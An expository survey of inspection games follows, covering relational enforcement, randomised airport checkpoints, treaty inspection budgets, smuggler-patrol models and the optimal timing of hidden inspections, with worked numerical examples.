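An inspector who deals with the same inspectee for years has another reason to keep its word, since a skipped visit today may cost it the inspectee's compliance tomorrow. Achim and Knoepfle model this without any outside party to enforce the promise. (The 2021 working paper appeared as Wagner and Knoepfle; Achim is the former Peter Wagner.)

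In their model, a firm is either in compliance or out of it, and only the firm observes which. Shocks arrive at random times. After each shock, a firm making full effort is in compliance with high probability but not certainty, and a firm making no effort is out of compliance. Nothing changes between shocks. The firm reports its state to the inspector, who can check the report only by paying for an inspection. The inspector can also impose fines, but the firm can always close down, which limits how severely the inspector can punish it. The inspector would lose more if the relationship broke down than it spends on inspections.

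The main theorem describes the best equilibrium for the inspector among those in which the firm always makes full effort and reports truthfully. While the firm reports compliance, it pays nothing, and the inspector visits at regular intervals. If the firm admits a breach, the inspections stop, and the firm pays a lump sum at once and a steady fine until it is back in compliance. The inspection schedule then restarts from the beginning. The lump sum grows as the next inspection approaches, so the firm gains nothing by waiting to see whether it can fix the problem in time. If an inspection exposed a false report, the firm would receive the maximum punishment.

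Every inspection confirms what the inspector already knows. The inspector still inspects because the firm knows when inspections are due. If the inspector skips one, the firm leaves the relationship because it concludes that the inspector has stopped paying attention. Achim and Knoepfle intend this exit to stand in for what would really happen, such as a period of shirking and an effort by the inspector to restore its reputation.

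Random visits give an uncommitted inspector no advantage over regular ones. When no visit happens in a given week, the firm cannot tell whether the inspector postponed a random visit or never planned one for that week. The inspector will therefore randomise between an early date and a late one only if both are equally good for it. It could then always choose the early date and be no worse off, and Achim and Knoepfle show that this can preserve the firm's incentives.

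Inspections would be much cheaper if the inspector could commit in advance to a random rate. Suppose effort costs the firm 1 a year, shocks come once a year on average, and a firm making a full effort is in compliance after 90% of them. Both sides discount the future at 5% a year, and the worst punishment leaves the firm 50 worse off. By the formulas in Achim and Knoepfle's *Relational enforcement*, an inspector that cannot commit must visit after about every 2.7 years of unbroken compliance. One that can commit could visit at random, on average once in 23 years of compliance. The gap is large partly because a firm facing regular visits has little to fear just after one, while a random visit could come at any time. The size of the gap depends on the numbers chosen, but Achim and Knoepfle prove that the random scheme is always cheaper.

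The result depends on breaches lasting. If a factory's filters stay broken until someone repairs them, an inspection next year gives the factory a reason to maintain them now. But if compliance can change daily, the firm can expect to be compliant again by the time the inspector arrives. As the frequency of shocks tends to infinity, the interval between inspections shrinks to zero and their cost grows without limit. The model therefore suits maintenance and risk controls better than fare dodging, where each journey is a new decision.

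The inspectee must also be able to see the inspections. Wagner and Knoepfle contrast their result with a 2003 model by Ben-Porath and Kahneman in which the inspectee cannot see them. In that model, some violations have to occur so that the players can tell whether the inspector is doing its job, but violations become rarer as the players care more about the future.

### When the inspectee does not know the rate

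In theory, announcing an inspection rate has no effect if nobody can check it. The inspector gains by inspecting less than it promised, and the inspectee expects this, so the game is the same as if there had been no announcement. It is probably more common for the inspector to keep its promise but for some inspectees to be wrong about the rate.

Suppose the inspector in the first example commits to 25%, but a few inspectees believe the rate is below 20% and therefore violate. The inspector's average payoff is −8.25 against these inspectees and −0.25 against those who comply. If one inspectee in twenty makes this mistake, the inspector averages −0.65. Commitment remains worthwhile until one in eight makes it, when the average falls to −1.25, the same as without commitment. The mistaken inspectees also do badly, losing 0.25 on average, but this doesn't help the inspector, who wanted to prevent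 the violations.

People who have to learn the rate by watching will often get it wrong. At a true rate of one in five, someone who watches ten occasions has about an 11% chance of seeing no inspections, and may conclude that there aren't any. Publishing the rate avoids this if people believe it. People who overestimate the rate help the inspector for a while, because they comply when they need not. An inspector that relied on these overestimates to inspect less would lose the benefit as people learned the true rate.

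### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles International Airport have used software to randomise their inspections since August 2007. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes the software, which chooses where to put checkpoints on the roads into the airport and, since November 2007, which terminals the dog teams patrol. It treats the police as the leader in a game. Several types of attacker, from amateurs to well-financed terrorists, observe the police's policy and then choose a target or stay away. The software computes the best probabilities for the police, given how each type would respond, and uses them to draw the schedule. With two checkpoints for three roads, for example, it might cover the two most important roads 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time.

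Previously, according to Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, the police ran one checkpoint a day and moved it through a fixed, repeating sequence. An attacker who had worked out the sequence could predict which road would be open on any given date.

The airport avoids much of the commitment problem because the police decide where to send their officers and dogs, not whether to pay for them. Officers could still undo the randomisation by overriding the schedule, but the software warns them if they force an unlikely choice or forbid a likely one. Taylor and colleagues report that users had not changed the recommended schedules.

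On the model's own scale of police payoffs, three dog teams scheduled by the program did better than six assigned to terminals with equal probability. On one Friday, the three teams scored 1.37 and the six scored −1.47. This shows how much weighting the targets can matter, but the program was designed to maximise this score, so it was almost certain to score higher. In the model, one of the two types of attacker chose not to attack when there were two checkpoints, even when the police placed them with equal probability.

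Taylor and colleagues also tested the assumption that an indifferent attacker chooses what is best for the defender. When simulated attackers instead broke ties at random, or in the way worst for the police, the results for the dog patrols changed little. The researchers also report laboratory experiments in which people played attackers trying to steal gold guarded by pirates and were paid according to their results. The subjects' knowledge of the defence ranged from nothing to the exact probabilities. The program's schedules beat equal-probability schedules in every condition, often by a large margin. This is better evidence than the model's scores because real people chose the attacks, though the subjects had much less at stake than a terrorist and were probably less patient.

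Evidence from the airport is thinner. Records of one shift over two weeks show that the police used some checkpoints more than others, and that the pattern changed from one week to the next. One checkpoint was idle in the first week and accounted for 14% of use in the second. In January 2009, the police found firearms in seven stops, including one with 16 handguns and several rifles. Nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints, and a larger budget had also allowed the police to run more checkpoints at a time. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that the arrests were not a controlled test. Taylor and colleagues considered switching the system on and off on different days to measure its effect, but judged this impractical at best and possibly unethical. They also had no effective way to measure how many attackers the checkpoints had deterred.

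## Spreading limited inspections over time in treaty checks and customs patrols

The police at Los Angeles airport can set up checkpoints every day, but a treaty inspector may have only a few visits a year. The inspectee can usually count how many are left. A government that has agreed to three visits a year and received the third by June can cheat for the rest of the year without being inspected. Dresher included this problem in his 1962 game.

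The inspector can make at most m inspections over n periods. The inspectee sees every inspection and may commit one violation, in any period, or none. An inspection in the same period as the violation always detects it and ends the game. The game is zero-sum. The inspectee gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses the penalty b for a detected one, and both sides get 0 if it never commits a violation. Dresher gave the value of the game for b = 1, and von Stengel solved it for any b.

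### Working back from the last period

If the inspector has no inspections left, the inspectee violates safely and the inspector gets −1. If the inspector has one for every remaining period, it can inspect each time, so the inspectee complies and both get 0. In every other situation, the players face a 2×2 game. The value v(n, m) denotes the inspector's expected payoff with n periods and m inspections left.

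| Inspector's payoff | Inspectee complies now | Inspectee violates now |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | v(n − 1, m − 1) | b |
| Inspector does not inspect | v(n − 1, m) | −1 |

The left-hand column contains the values of games one period shorter, so anyone who has solved those games can fill in the table and solve the longer one.

In a game with three periods, one inspection and a penalty factor of 1, the calculation starts with two periods left and the inspection unused. If the inspectee complies now, inspecting leaves no inspection for the last period and gives the inspector a payoff of −1, while saving the inspection gives 0. If the inspectee violates now, the inspector gets 1 by inspecting and −1 by not inspecting. With inspection probability p, the inspector averages −p against compliance and 2p − 1 against a violation. These averages are equal at p = 1/3, so the value of this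 two-period game is −1/3.

That value goes into the table for the first of the three periods. Compliance now gives the inspector −1 if it visits and −1/3 if it doesn't, while a violation still gives 1 if it visits and −1 if it doesn't. The two columns have the same average at p = 1/4, so the value of the whole game is −1/2.

So the inspector visits in the first period with probability 1/4. If the visit is still unused in the second period, the inspector uses it then with probability 1/3, and if it is still unused in the third, the inspector uses it for certain. The overall probabilities of a visit in the three periods are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

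The inspector favours the last period to make waiting less attractive to the inspectee. If each period had a one-in-three chance of a visit, the inspectee could wait. Two times in three the visit would come in the first or second period, and the inspectee could then violate safely. Otherwise it would know that the inspector was coming in the third period and would comply. Waiting would earn it 2/3 on average. The unequal schedule reduces this to 1/2, which is also what the inspectee gets by violating in the first or second period. However, half of all visits then take place in the last period, when both sides know there will be nothing to find.

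Von Stengel notes that an inspector with a single inspection should always give every period the same probability except the last, which gets 1 + b times the probability of any other. With a penalty factor b of 4, the three periods above would have probabilities of 1/7, 1/7 and 5/7. A heavy penalty makes it worth holding the inspection back, because the inspectee will not dare to violate while an inspection is certain to come.

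### The general solution

Von Stengel's formula for any number of periods and inspections uses the sum

s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) · b^(m−i), for i from 0 to m,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. With n periods and m inspections left, the inspector should inspect now with probability

p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m).

In the example, s(3, 1) = b + 3 = 4 and s(2, 0) = 1, so the ratio s(2, 0)/s(3, 1) is again 1/4. When the inspectee plans one violation, its expected gain is C(n − 1, m)/s(n, m), which is 2/4 here.

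If b is 0, the inspector stops a violator but imposes no penalty. Only the last term of the sum is then nonzero, so s(n, m) is C(n, m) and p equals m/n. An inspector with three visits for twelve months would inspect in the first month with probability 1/4, and every set of three months would be equally likely.

The formula offers a rough way to examine the old dispute over whether a test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year. Purely for illustration, we can assume that seismometers register 20 suspicious events a year and that the penalty factor is 4.

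| Inspections for 20 events | Share of events the budget could cover | Inspection probability at the first event | Inspectee's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 11.5% | 0.42 |
| 7 | 35% | 19.3% | 0.04 |

In this example, the four extra visits cut a violator's expected gain by more than nine-tenths, so the number of visits was worth negotiating over. The result depends heavily on the penalty. If b were 1, the expected gain would fall only from 0.72 to 0.37.

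Even with seven visits available, the inspector checks the first period with a probability below 1/5. In a single encounter with the same penalty, the inspection probability is exactly 1/5. Von Stengel's formulas imply that the probability in the longer game stays below 1/5 whenever the inspector has fewer visits than periods left. An inspectee that complies today can still cheat later, so to make it indifferent between complying and cheating today, the inspector must leave some profit in cheating today.

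Working through the shorter games also saves a lot of computation. There are 77,520 ways to distribute seven inspections over 20 events, but the recursive method needs fewer than 140 small games, because only the numbers of remaining events and inspections matter. Von Stengel expects that analysts of new variants will mostly compute solutions instead of looking for a formula.

### Violations the inspector never hears about

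Kuhn noticed a gap in the recursion, which assumes that the inspector learns of violations even in periods without an inspection.

The gap does no harm if the inspectee plans only one violation. Once that violation has succeeded, the inspector's later choices make no difference, so the inspector can act as though the violation were still to come.

An inspectee that plans several violations complicates the problem, because an inspector who missed the first may still catch the second. Von Stengel's main result is that the inspector can again ignore how many violations the inspectee has committed or still plans, since this number does not appear in the formula for p. With three periods, one inspection and b = 1, an inspectee that plans two violations commits one in the first period with probability 5/12 instead of 1/4, and its expected gain rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The inspector still visits with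 probabilities of 1/4, then 1/3, then 1. Von Stengel looked for an intuitive reason that covers all cases but did not find one, and the best explanation he can offer is the algebra of the proof.

The result requires the penalty for each violation to be proportional to the reward that violation would bring, and von Stengel proves that no weaker condition is enough. The rewards may differ from one violation to the next. He has in mind a state that steals nuclear material in several batches, the last of which completes a bomb and is worth far more than the others.

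Suppose the first theft is worth 1 and the second 10, and the inspector has one visit for three periods. The first period passes without a visit. If the penalty is 4 for the first theft and 40 for the second, the inspector should visit in the second period with probability 1/6, whether or not the first theft has happened. If the penalty is 4 for either theft, the inspector should visit with probability 1/6 if the first theft hasn't happened and 5/12 if it has. The inspector would then need to know whether the first theft has happened, which only the thief knows.

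Proportional penalties are plausible where a court sets fines according to the value at stake. Under other common rules, penalties aren't proportional. If a violator must also hand back its earlier gains, for example, the penalty grows with each undetected violation even though the next one is worth no more than the last. The consequences of breaking a treaty probably don't follow any such rule, in which case the formula is only an approximation.

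### Commitment when the visits can run out

Treaty inspectors also prefer compliance to a detected violation, a preference that is not reflected in the zero-sum game's payoffs. If a detected violation gives the inspector a payoff of −0.5 in the three-period example, and the inspectee's payoffs stay the same, the inspection probabilities do not change, because they depend only on the inspectee's payoffs. The inspectee now violates in the first period with probability 0.4, and in the second with probability 2/3 if neither a visit nor a violation has occurred. Ten plays of the game produce nine violations on average, of which the inspector catches two. The inspector's average payoff is −0.8 per game.

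If the inspector can commit to the same probabilities in advance, its payoff improves to −0.5. As in a single encounter, the indifferent inspectee then complies, but only while the inspector has a visit left. In half of cases, the visit comes in the first or second period, and the inspectee violates as soon as it is safe. In the other half, the inspector still has its visit left in the last period, and the inspectee never violates. The inspector never catches a violation, but the probability of one falls from 90% to 50%. The inspectee's average gain is 0.5 with or without the commitment.

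Visits cost no money in this model, but the inspector has a limited number of them, which tempts it to break its word. If it is sure the inspectee will comply today, it would rather save the visit, because a used visit no longer deters anyone. But an inspectee that expects the inspector to save its visits will not comply today, so the inspector has to be seen using visits it would prefer to keep.

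In the test-ban example, the expected gains in the table are also the chances that a committed inspector runs out of inspections before the last event. A would-be violator can therefore cheat without being inspected in 42% of years with three inspections and in about 4% with seven. The chance is zero only if the fixed number of inspections is at least the number of events.

### Keeping the inspectee from counting down

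One solution is to conceal the inspections. A state can hardly overlook a team of foreign inspectors, but it may not know when somebody examines a satellite image or the recording from a sealed camera. If the inspectee in the three-period example could not see the inspection, the inspector could choose each period with probability 1/3, and the inspectee would earn an average of 1/3 from a violation in any period, instead of 1/2.

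The other option is to give up the fixed number of inspections. Von Stengel proposes an agreed inspection frequency with a public random draw, so the inspectee would never see the budget run out. With 20 events and a penalty factor of 4, a separate draw at each event with a 21% chance of inspection would deter every violation. The inspector would make 4.2 visits a year on average, fewer than the seven that still left a violator some hope. But the draws would require more than seven visits in about 4% of years. A government that regards the inspectors as spies may insist on a ceiling, and once the inspector reached it, the inspectee could again cheat safely for the rest of the year.

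Avenhaus and Krieger found that a flexible number of inspections gave exactly the same payoffs as a fixed number in a three-period game, which they solved completely. Practitioners had told them that flexibility ought to help the inspector, because an inspectee who knows only the expected number of visits can never be sure that no more are coming. In the game, the inspector settles its whole plan at the start and has to keep only to an expected number. An inspector with an average of two visits could choose two of the three periods at random, or toss a coin to decide between one visit and three. Avenhaus and Krieger conjecture that the result also holds for longer games.

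Their inspectee, however, must commit its violation in one of the periods. If it waits until the last period and the inspector still has a visit left, it has to violate during an inspection. Dresher's inspectee would not violate in that situation, so it does better against a fixed number of visits. With one visit for three periods and b = 1, it gains 1/2 against a fixed number and only 1/3 against independent draws that average one visit. Whether a flexible number helps the inspector therefore depends on whether the inspectee can call off the violation, as states that have signed a treaty usually can.

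Avenhaus and Krieger also reject the argument that an inspectee facing a fixed number of inspections could wait for the last one and then cheat. They write that this is not an equilibrium strategy in any of the games they solve. They are right when the inspector cannot commit to a strategy in advance, because the inspector then holds back enough visits to make waiting no better than cheating early. But in von Stengel's game, where the inspector can commit, the inspectee does wait for the last visit, so the practitioners' worry seems justified in that case.

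### Smugglers and patrol boats

From the 1970s, many researchers applied the problem to smuggling at sea instead of treaties. Thomas and Nisgav published the first of these models in 1976. In it, a smuggler has a limited number of nights to get his cargo across a long, narrow strait before it becomes worthless. Their example of such a cargo is secret information. The patrol has radar and faster boats, but the land hides the smuggler's boat until it is well away from the shore. Customs can patrol on only some of the nights.

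Because the cargo is perishable, the smuggler has to cross exactly once. With k patrols left for n nights, customs should patrol tonight with probability k/n, whatever the penalty, and the smuggler should be equally likely to choose any night. Suppose there are three nights and one patrol, and the smuggler gains 1 by getting through and loses 1 if the patrol catches him. He gains 1/3 on average, compared with 1/2 for Dresher's inspectee, who has the same payoffs but can abandon the attempt.

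Avenhaus and Krieger added a first step in which the smuggler decides, irreversibly, whether to go into the business at all. He stays out if the chance that a patrol is at sea on a given night, multiplied by the chance that it catches him, is above 1/(1 + b), the formula from the single encounter. If b is 4 and a patrol catches half the boats that cross while it is out, customs must patrol on more than 12 nights in 30. A fixed number of patrols can thus deter a smuggler who must decide at the start, but it cannot completely deter one who decides each night and can see how many patrols are left.

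Thomas and Nisgav also asked what customs should do with two boats, but only set up the equations. Baston and Bostock's *A generalized inspection game* (1991) extended their work and gave a closed-form expression for the smuggler's expected payoff when the boats differ in quality. Avenhaus and Krieger later supplied the schedules that achieve this payoff, and they consider those schedules the part a customs officer would need.

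Sending two boats out on the same night is worthwhile only if their chance of catching the smuggler together is greater than the sum of their separate chances, for instance because one drives him towards the other. Suppose one boat catches him 40% of the time and the other 50%, and together they catch him 70% of the time, as they would if they searched independently. Over ten nights, the weaker boat can patrol twice and the better one three times. If customs never sends both on the same night, the smuggler's overall chance of being caught is 23%. If it sends them out together twice and the better boat alone once, his chance is 19%. With that same schedule, it would be 25% if the pair never missed him. Garnaev extended the analysis to three boats and found that the smuggler should still treat all nights alike.

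### Smugglers who come back

Sakaguchi introduced repeated smuggling in 1977 with a game in which the smuggler loses 1 each time customs catches him and then carries on. This fits an organisation that hires couriers better than a smuggler working alone. If he must make a given number of trips, customs, with k patrols for n nights, again patrols each night with probability k/n, and his expected payoff is that of a single trip multiplied by the number of trips. With ten nights, three patrols and four trips, he expects 1.2 captures and 2.8 successes, a net gain of 1.6. Neither side can do better by reacting to earlier nights.

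In a later version of the game, the smuggler is allowed to skip some of his trips, and Sakaguchi found the same proportional result. Ferguson and Melolidakis showed that Sakaguchi had left one case undefined. When the smuggler has a planned trip for every remaining night, skipping a night also means losing a trip, and Sakaguchi did not specify how that loss affects the smuggler's payoff. His result is correct for only one of the many ways to define this case.

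They proposed a more natural one, with an example about toxic waste. A firm has several truckloads to get rid of. It can dispose of a load legally at a cost of q, or dump it in the river for nothing and lose 1 if an inspector is watching. It can dump at most one load a day, and the inspector has enough staff to watch on only some days. At the end, the inspector visits the firm's yard and makes it dispose legally of whatever is left.

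If the firm has one load for every day, the inspector should watch each day with probability q, however many days and inspections remain, until it runs out of inspections or has enough for every remaining day. With 20 days, one inspection and q = 1/2, it should use that inspection on the first day half the time. Ferguson and Melolidakis contrast this with the maxim that a threat is more powerful than its execution. In Dresher's game, the inspector saves its visit because the inspectee is waiting to use its one opportunity. Here the firm has a new load every day and gains nothing by postponing it, so only today's choice between a cost of q and the risk of losing 1 matters.

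Even the best schedule doesn't protect the river, because one inspection in 20 days is too few. Legal disposal of all 20 loads would cost the firm 10. Under this schedule it expects to pay just under 1, since it dumps almost everything and pays for being caught once.

Timing matters more if a capture puts the smuggler out of business. *A Compulsory Smuggling Model of Inspection Game Taking Account of Fulfillment Probabilities* (Hohzaki, 2006) assumes this, and also that a patrol may fail. When patrol and smuggler are out on the same day, customs may catch him, he may get through, or neither may happen. If he has to smuggle on every remaining day, customs gains nothing from surprise and should use all its patrols on the first days. With ten days, three patrols and a 50% chance of capture each time, customs has an 87.5% chance of catching him whichever days it patrols, but if it waited for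 the last three days, seven shipments would already have arrived.

In a later model, *An Inspection Game with Smuggler's Decision on the Amount of Contraband*, Hohzaki (2011) lets the smuggler choose how much to carry. He found that if the risk of capture is the same for any load, the smuggler should ship either everything or nothing, because splitting the cargo would expose him to the same risk several times. A large enough cargo is worth sending even when customs patrols every day. Suppose a patrol catches him 40% of the time and lets him through 50% of the time, and the penalty for capture equals the value of ten units of cargo. On average, he then loses four units to penalties and delivers half his cargo, so he gains by shipping anything over eight units. More patrols would not stop him, though better boats or a heavier penalty might.

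In a later game by Sakaguchi, the value of the cargo varies randomly from night to night. The smuggler has n nights in which to make one crossing, and he passes up a poor cargo in the hope of a better one. If there were no patrols and each cargo were equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, he would expect 0.5 from a single night and 0.625 from two. With patrols, both sides know the value of that night's cargo when they choose, so customs can also take it into account.

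### What customs authorities do

In these models, the smuggler knows how many patrols customs has left. Hohzaki justifies this assumption by pointing out that customs is a public body whose boats anyone can watch. Avenhaus and Krieger add that its rules come from the state and that smugglers can observe its habits over a long time. Hohzaki also assumes that customs learns through intelligence work about smuggling on days when it did not patrol, which is harder to accept. Von Stengel's inspector does not need this information. Avenhaus and Krieger ask whether the same is true of Hohzaki's inspector, but leave the question open.

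They found no published case of a customs service that uses these strait-control models. As far as they know, the models of repeated smuggling did not begin with a study of a real inspection problem. The conclusions also change a great deal with small changes in the assumptions, such as whether the smuggler must cross or can choose not to. A customs service would have to settle these points about its own smugglers before using any of the formulas.

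Customs law combines random checks with targeting, in line with the results of inspection games. Under the World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, members must concentrate customs controls on high-risk consignments and speed up the release of low-risk ones. They may also select consignments at random as part of their risk management. The European Union's customs code requires authorities to base controls other than random checks mainly on computerised risk analysis.

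Neither text specifies how many checks should be random, but some should be. If customs opened only suspicious containers, smugglers would learn to use unsuspicious ones. Random checks of low-risk goods also show how much the risk analysis misses, which customs cannot learn from the containers it already suspects.

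## Choosing inspection times to shorten the delay before detection

A customs patrol finds nothing if it goes out the night after a smuggler crosses, but many violations last longer than a crossing. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) gives the example of a plant that releases its sewage into a river because treatment would cost more. Every day until somebody checks the water, the plant saves money and the river gets worse. The inspector wants to find such a violation soon after it starts, while the inspectee wants it to continue for as long as possible.

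Avenhaus and Krieger call this playing for time. In other games, the inspector wins only if he detects the violation before a deadline. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) calls the longest acceptable delay the critical time. For nuclear material, it depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts. Dresher's treaty game and the smuggling games are mathematically deadline games, because an inspection catches the violation if it takes place in the same period and is useless later.

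The standard delay game covers one year and ends with a thorough check that exposes any violation. Before that, the inspector can make a fixed number of inspections. The inspectee gains the time between the start of the violation and its discovery, and the inspector loses the same amount. In the simplest version, the inspectee is certain to commit one violation and chooses only when to start it.

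### One hidden inspection

Suppose the inspector can inspect once during the year, and the inspection always exposes a violation that has already started. If the inspectee knows the date, the best date is the middle of the year. A violation that starts on 1 January then lasts half a year, and so does one that starts just after the inspection and runs to the end of the year. Any other date would make one of the two last longer.

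The inspector can detect cheating sooner if the inspectee neither knows the date nor notices the inspection, as when someone takes a water sample downstream at night. But if every day of the year is equally likely to be chosen, a plant that starts polluting on 1 January can still continue for half a year on average before it is caught. Diamond (1982), in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, worked out which dates the inspector should favour.

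Consider an inspectee who could start at time t and wonders whether to wait one more day. Waiting shortens the violation by a day. But if the inspection happens to fall on that day, waiting gains the inspectee the whole rest of the year, 1 − t, because the inspection finds nothing and nobody looks again until the final check. The gain and the loss balance if the probability density of an inspection at time t, written q(t), satisfies

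q(t) · (1 − t) = 1, so that q(t) = 1/(1 − t).

The density rises during the year because cheating after the inspection is worth less when little of the year remains. The probability that the inspection has happened by time t is −ln(1 − t), which reaches 1 at t = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The inspector therefore never inspects after that time, which is 19 August in a calendar year.

A violation that starts at time s, on or before that date, lasts until the end of the year if the inspection is already over, and otherwise until the inspection. Its expected length is

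−(1 − s) · ln(1 − s) + ∫ (t − s)/(1 − t) dt, for t from s to 1 − 1/e.

This equals 1/e for every s, so the inspectee can expect a violation to go undetected for about 0.37 of a year, or 134 days, whichever date up to 19 August it chooses to start. The known mid-year inspection allowed 183 days. Starting after 19 August is worse for the inspectee because fewer than 134 days of the year are left.

Rothenstein and Zamir show that neither side can settle on a fixed date, just as neither could settle on a fixed choice in the ticket game, so the inspectee has to randomise too. In equilibrium, the inspectee starts the violation on 1 January with probability 1/e, about 37%. The probability that it has started by time t is 1/(e(1 − t)), which is 74% by the middle of the year and reaches 1 on 19 August. If the inspector postpones the inspection by a day, any violation already under way lasts a day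 longer, but the inspector can catch one that starts on that day. These effects cancel out on every date up to 19 August. When both sides play this way, the inspection finds the violation 63% of the time, and the final check finds it in the remaining cases.

The inspector's strategy is easy to carry out. A computer draws a number u between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the inspector inspects at time 1 − e^(−u). For example, a draw of 0.5 gives 24 May.

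The hidden inspection lowers the average delay but raises the longest possible one. If the inspection comes in early January and the violation starts a day later, the violation lasts almost the whole year, whereas a known mid-year inspection never allows more than six months. This matters if long delays do disproportionate harm, and Diamond also gave a procedure for computing the best dates in such cases. Even the dates for the simple case work fairly well. If the harm grows with the square of the delay, they keep the expected harm at 0.20 or below, compared with 0.25 for the known mid-year inspection.

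### Several hidden inspections

With two hidden inspections, the first falls between 1 January and 2 June and the second between 2 June and 14 October. One random number determines both dates, so the gap between them is always between 4.4 and 5.3 months. For example, a draw of 0.5 puts them on 21 March and 25 August. If the dates were drawn independently, both inspections could fall in the same week and leave most of the year uncovered.

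The expected delay falls to 0.21 of a year with two inspections and to 0.15 with three. For a larger number k, Diamond found that the delay is very close to 1/(2k + 2/3) of a year. If inspections are evenly spaced and the inspectee knows the dates, the delay is 1/(k + 1). With twelve inspections a year, this is 28 days if the inspectee knows the dates and 15 if it doesn't. An inspectee who knows the dates can start cheating just after an inspection and go undetected for a whole interval, while one who doesn't will, on average, start about halfway through an interval.

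### When the inspectee sees the inspections

If the inspectee sees each inspection, as in Dresher's game, it can wait until one is over and then start.

With a single inspection at time t, the inspectee can start at once and gain t, or start after the inspection and gain 1 − t. The inspector again does best to come in the middle of the year. The inspectee chooses each option half the time and expects a delay of 0.5. A random date that averages out to mid-year gives the same result. (The answer can change when the inspectee has to keep up a steady effort instead of choosing when to start one violation.)

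Avenhaus and Krieger classify these games by whether each side plans everything at the start or decides step by step. An inspectee that cannot see the inspections may as well plan everything at the start, because it will learn nothing new later. The table shows the strategies from models in which inspections can take place at any time and always expose a violation.

| | Inspector fixes all dates at the start | Inspector sets each date after the previous inspection |
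|---|---|---|
| Inspectee plans at the start | Random dates (Diamond) | Solved only in special cases |
| Inspectee decides after each inspection | Evenly spaced dates (Avenhaus-Krieger model) | The same evenly spaced dates (Avenhaus-Canty model) |

The expected delay depends heavily on whether the inspectee plans everything at the start or decides as the game proceeds. The same choice by the inspector makes no difference to the delay in any case that Avenhaus and Krieger have compared. The game continues only if an inspection has found nothing, so the inspector can plan for that result from the beginning instead of waiting to see it.

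False alarms complicate this reasoning because, once a closer look clears the inspectee, the inspector knows that no violation has started yet and could in principle use this knowledge to choose the next date. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) solved the case of two inspections with and without the use of this knowledge, and were surprised to find the same dates and payoffs. They suggest that the inspectee adjusts its behaviour to cancel the inspector's advantage, though they admit the argument has a weak point.

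Suppose an inspection misses half of all violations and raises a false alarm one time in ten. By their formulas, an inspectee that has waited until after the first inspection then starts a violation with a probability of about 67% if there was a false alarm and 48% if there wasn't. Weighted by how often false alarms occur, the average is exactly 50%, the same as when the inspector fixes both dates at the start.

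*Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) also lets the inspectee comply. If it cheats, it gains in proportion to the delay before detection and loses a fixed amount when caught. Suppose a plant saves 1 million euros a year by polluting, and there are no false alarms. With one visible inspection, the plant complies if getting caught costs it more than 500,000 euros, its savings over half a year. If the inspection is hidden, about 370,000 euros is enough. A heavier penalty gives the inspector more choice of dates. At 750,000 euros, a visible inspection on any date between the end of March and the end of September deters the plant.

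In practice, an inspectee may notice some inspections and not others. In Rothenstein and Zamir's model, the inspectee learns of the inspection only if the inspector raises a false alarm, and then starts its violation at once. If inspections never miss a violation, the false alarm probability is the chance that an inspectee who has not yet started finds out that the inspection is over. Their formula gives an expected delay of 0.38 when this chance is 10% and 0.42 when it is 50%. An inspector who can hide only half of its inspections therefore gets more than half the benefit of hiding them all.

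### Inspections that miss violations

Now suppose that an inspection exposes an existing violation only half the time. If the inspector still came at mid-year, a violation that started on 1 January would last nine months on average, and one that started just after the inspection would last six, so the inspectee would start on 1 January. The inspector should come earlier, after four months, which makes the expected delay eight months in both cases.

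In the Avenhaus-Krieger model with detection probability D and k visible inspections, the inspections occur at intervals of D/(1 + kD) from the start of the year. The expected delay is 1/(1 + kD), which is also the time left after the last inspection. As D approaches zero, all the inspections move towards the start of the year because the inspectee has little reason to wait for them.

Hidden inspections also happen earlier. With one hidden inspection and a detection probability of one half, the latest possible date is 24 May instead of 19 August. The next table gives the expected delays as fractions of a year.

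| | One inspection | Two inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, always detects | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Visible, always detects | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Hidden, detects half the time | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Visible, detects half the time | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The figure of 0.43 comes from a formula that Avenhaus and Krieger conjecture but have not fully proved. Hiding the inspections helps less when they are unreliable. With a single inspection, hiding it shortens the delay by 26% if detection is certain, but by only 9% if the inspection misses half of all violations.

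For visible inspections, the expected delay depends only on the product of the number of inspections and the detection probability. Four inspections that each detect a violation half the time do as well as two that always detect it. An inspector can therefore choose between a few thorough inspections and many light ones. Avenhaus and Krieger give the example of a plant with 100 seals, where a violator must falsify three and the inspector wants an expected delay of 2.9 months. Either four inspections of 40 seals each or seven of 18 would achieve this. The seven inspections check fewer seals in total, 126 instead of 160, but the inspector has to travel to the plant three more times. If the fixed cost of an inspection is more than the cost of checking 20 seals, four inspections are the cheapest choice.

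False alarms also make the inspection dates earlier. In the model, an inspectee who has already started a violation no longer risks a false alarm, which gives it another reason to start early. The size of this effect depends on how much the inspectee loses from a false alarm. Avenhaus and Krieger expect the effect to be very small and conclude that planners can ignore it. In their numerical example, however, the inspectee's expected loss from a false alarm equals its gain from about five weeks of violation, and the two inspections fall about 2 and 4.5 months into the year. Without false alarms, they would fall at 3 and 6 months.

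### Working to a deadline

A known inspection date can be better than a random one when the inspector has a deadline. Suppose the inspector has one inspection that always detects a violation, and only needs to find the violation within six months. A known inspection in the middle of the year, together with the final check, always achieves this. Diamond's random date gives a shorter average delay but can miss the deadline. If the inspectee starts just before the middle of the year, there is a 69% chance that the inspection is already over, and the violation then lasts slightly more than six months.

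Hiding the inspection dates becomes useful again when the deadline is too short for the number of inspections. With a deadline of one month, an inspector needs twelve inspections a year to be sure of finding every violation in time. If it has only three, and their dates are hidden, it should be equally likely to inspect in any month, as customs should when facing a smuggler who must cross once. It will then catch a violation in time with probability 1/4. Diamond's inspector favours the early months because, in the delay game, a violation that starts late in the year is worth little, since the final check soon ends it. The inspector in the deadline game has no reason to do so, because a violation that goes undetected for a month is worth the same in November as in January.

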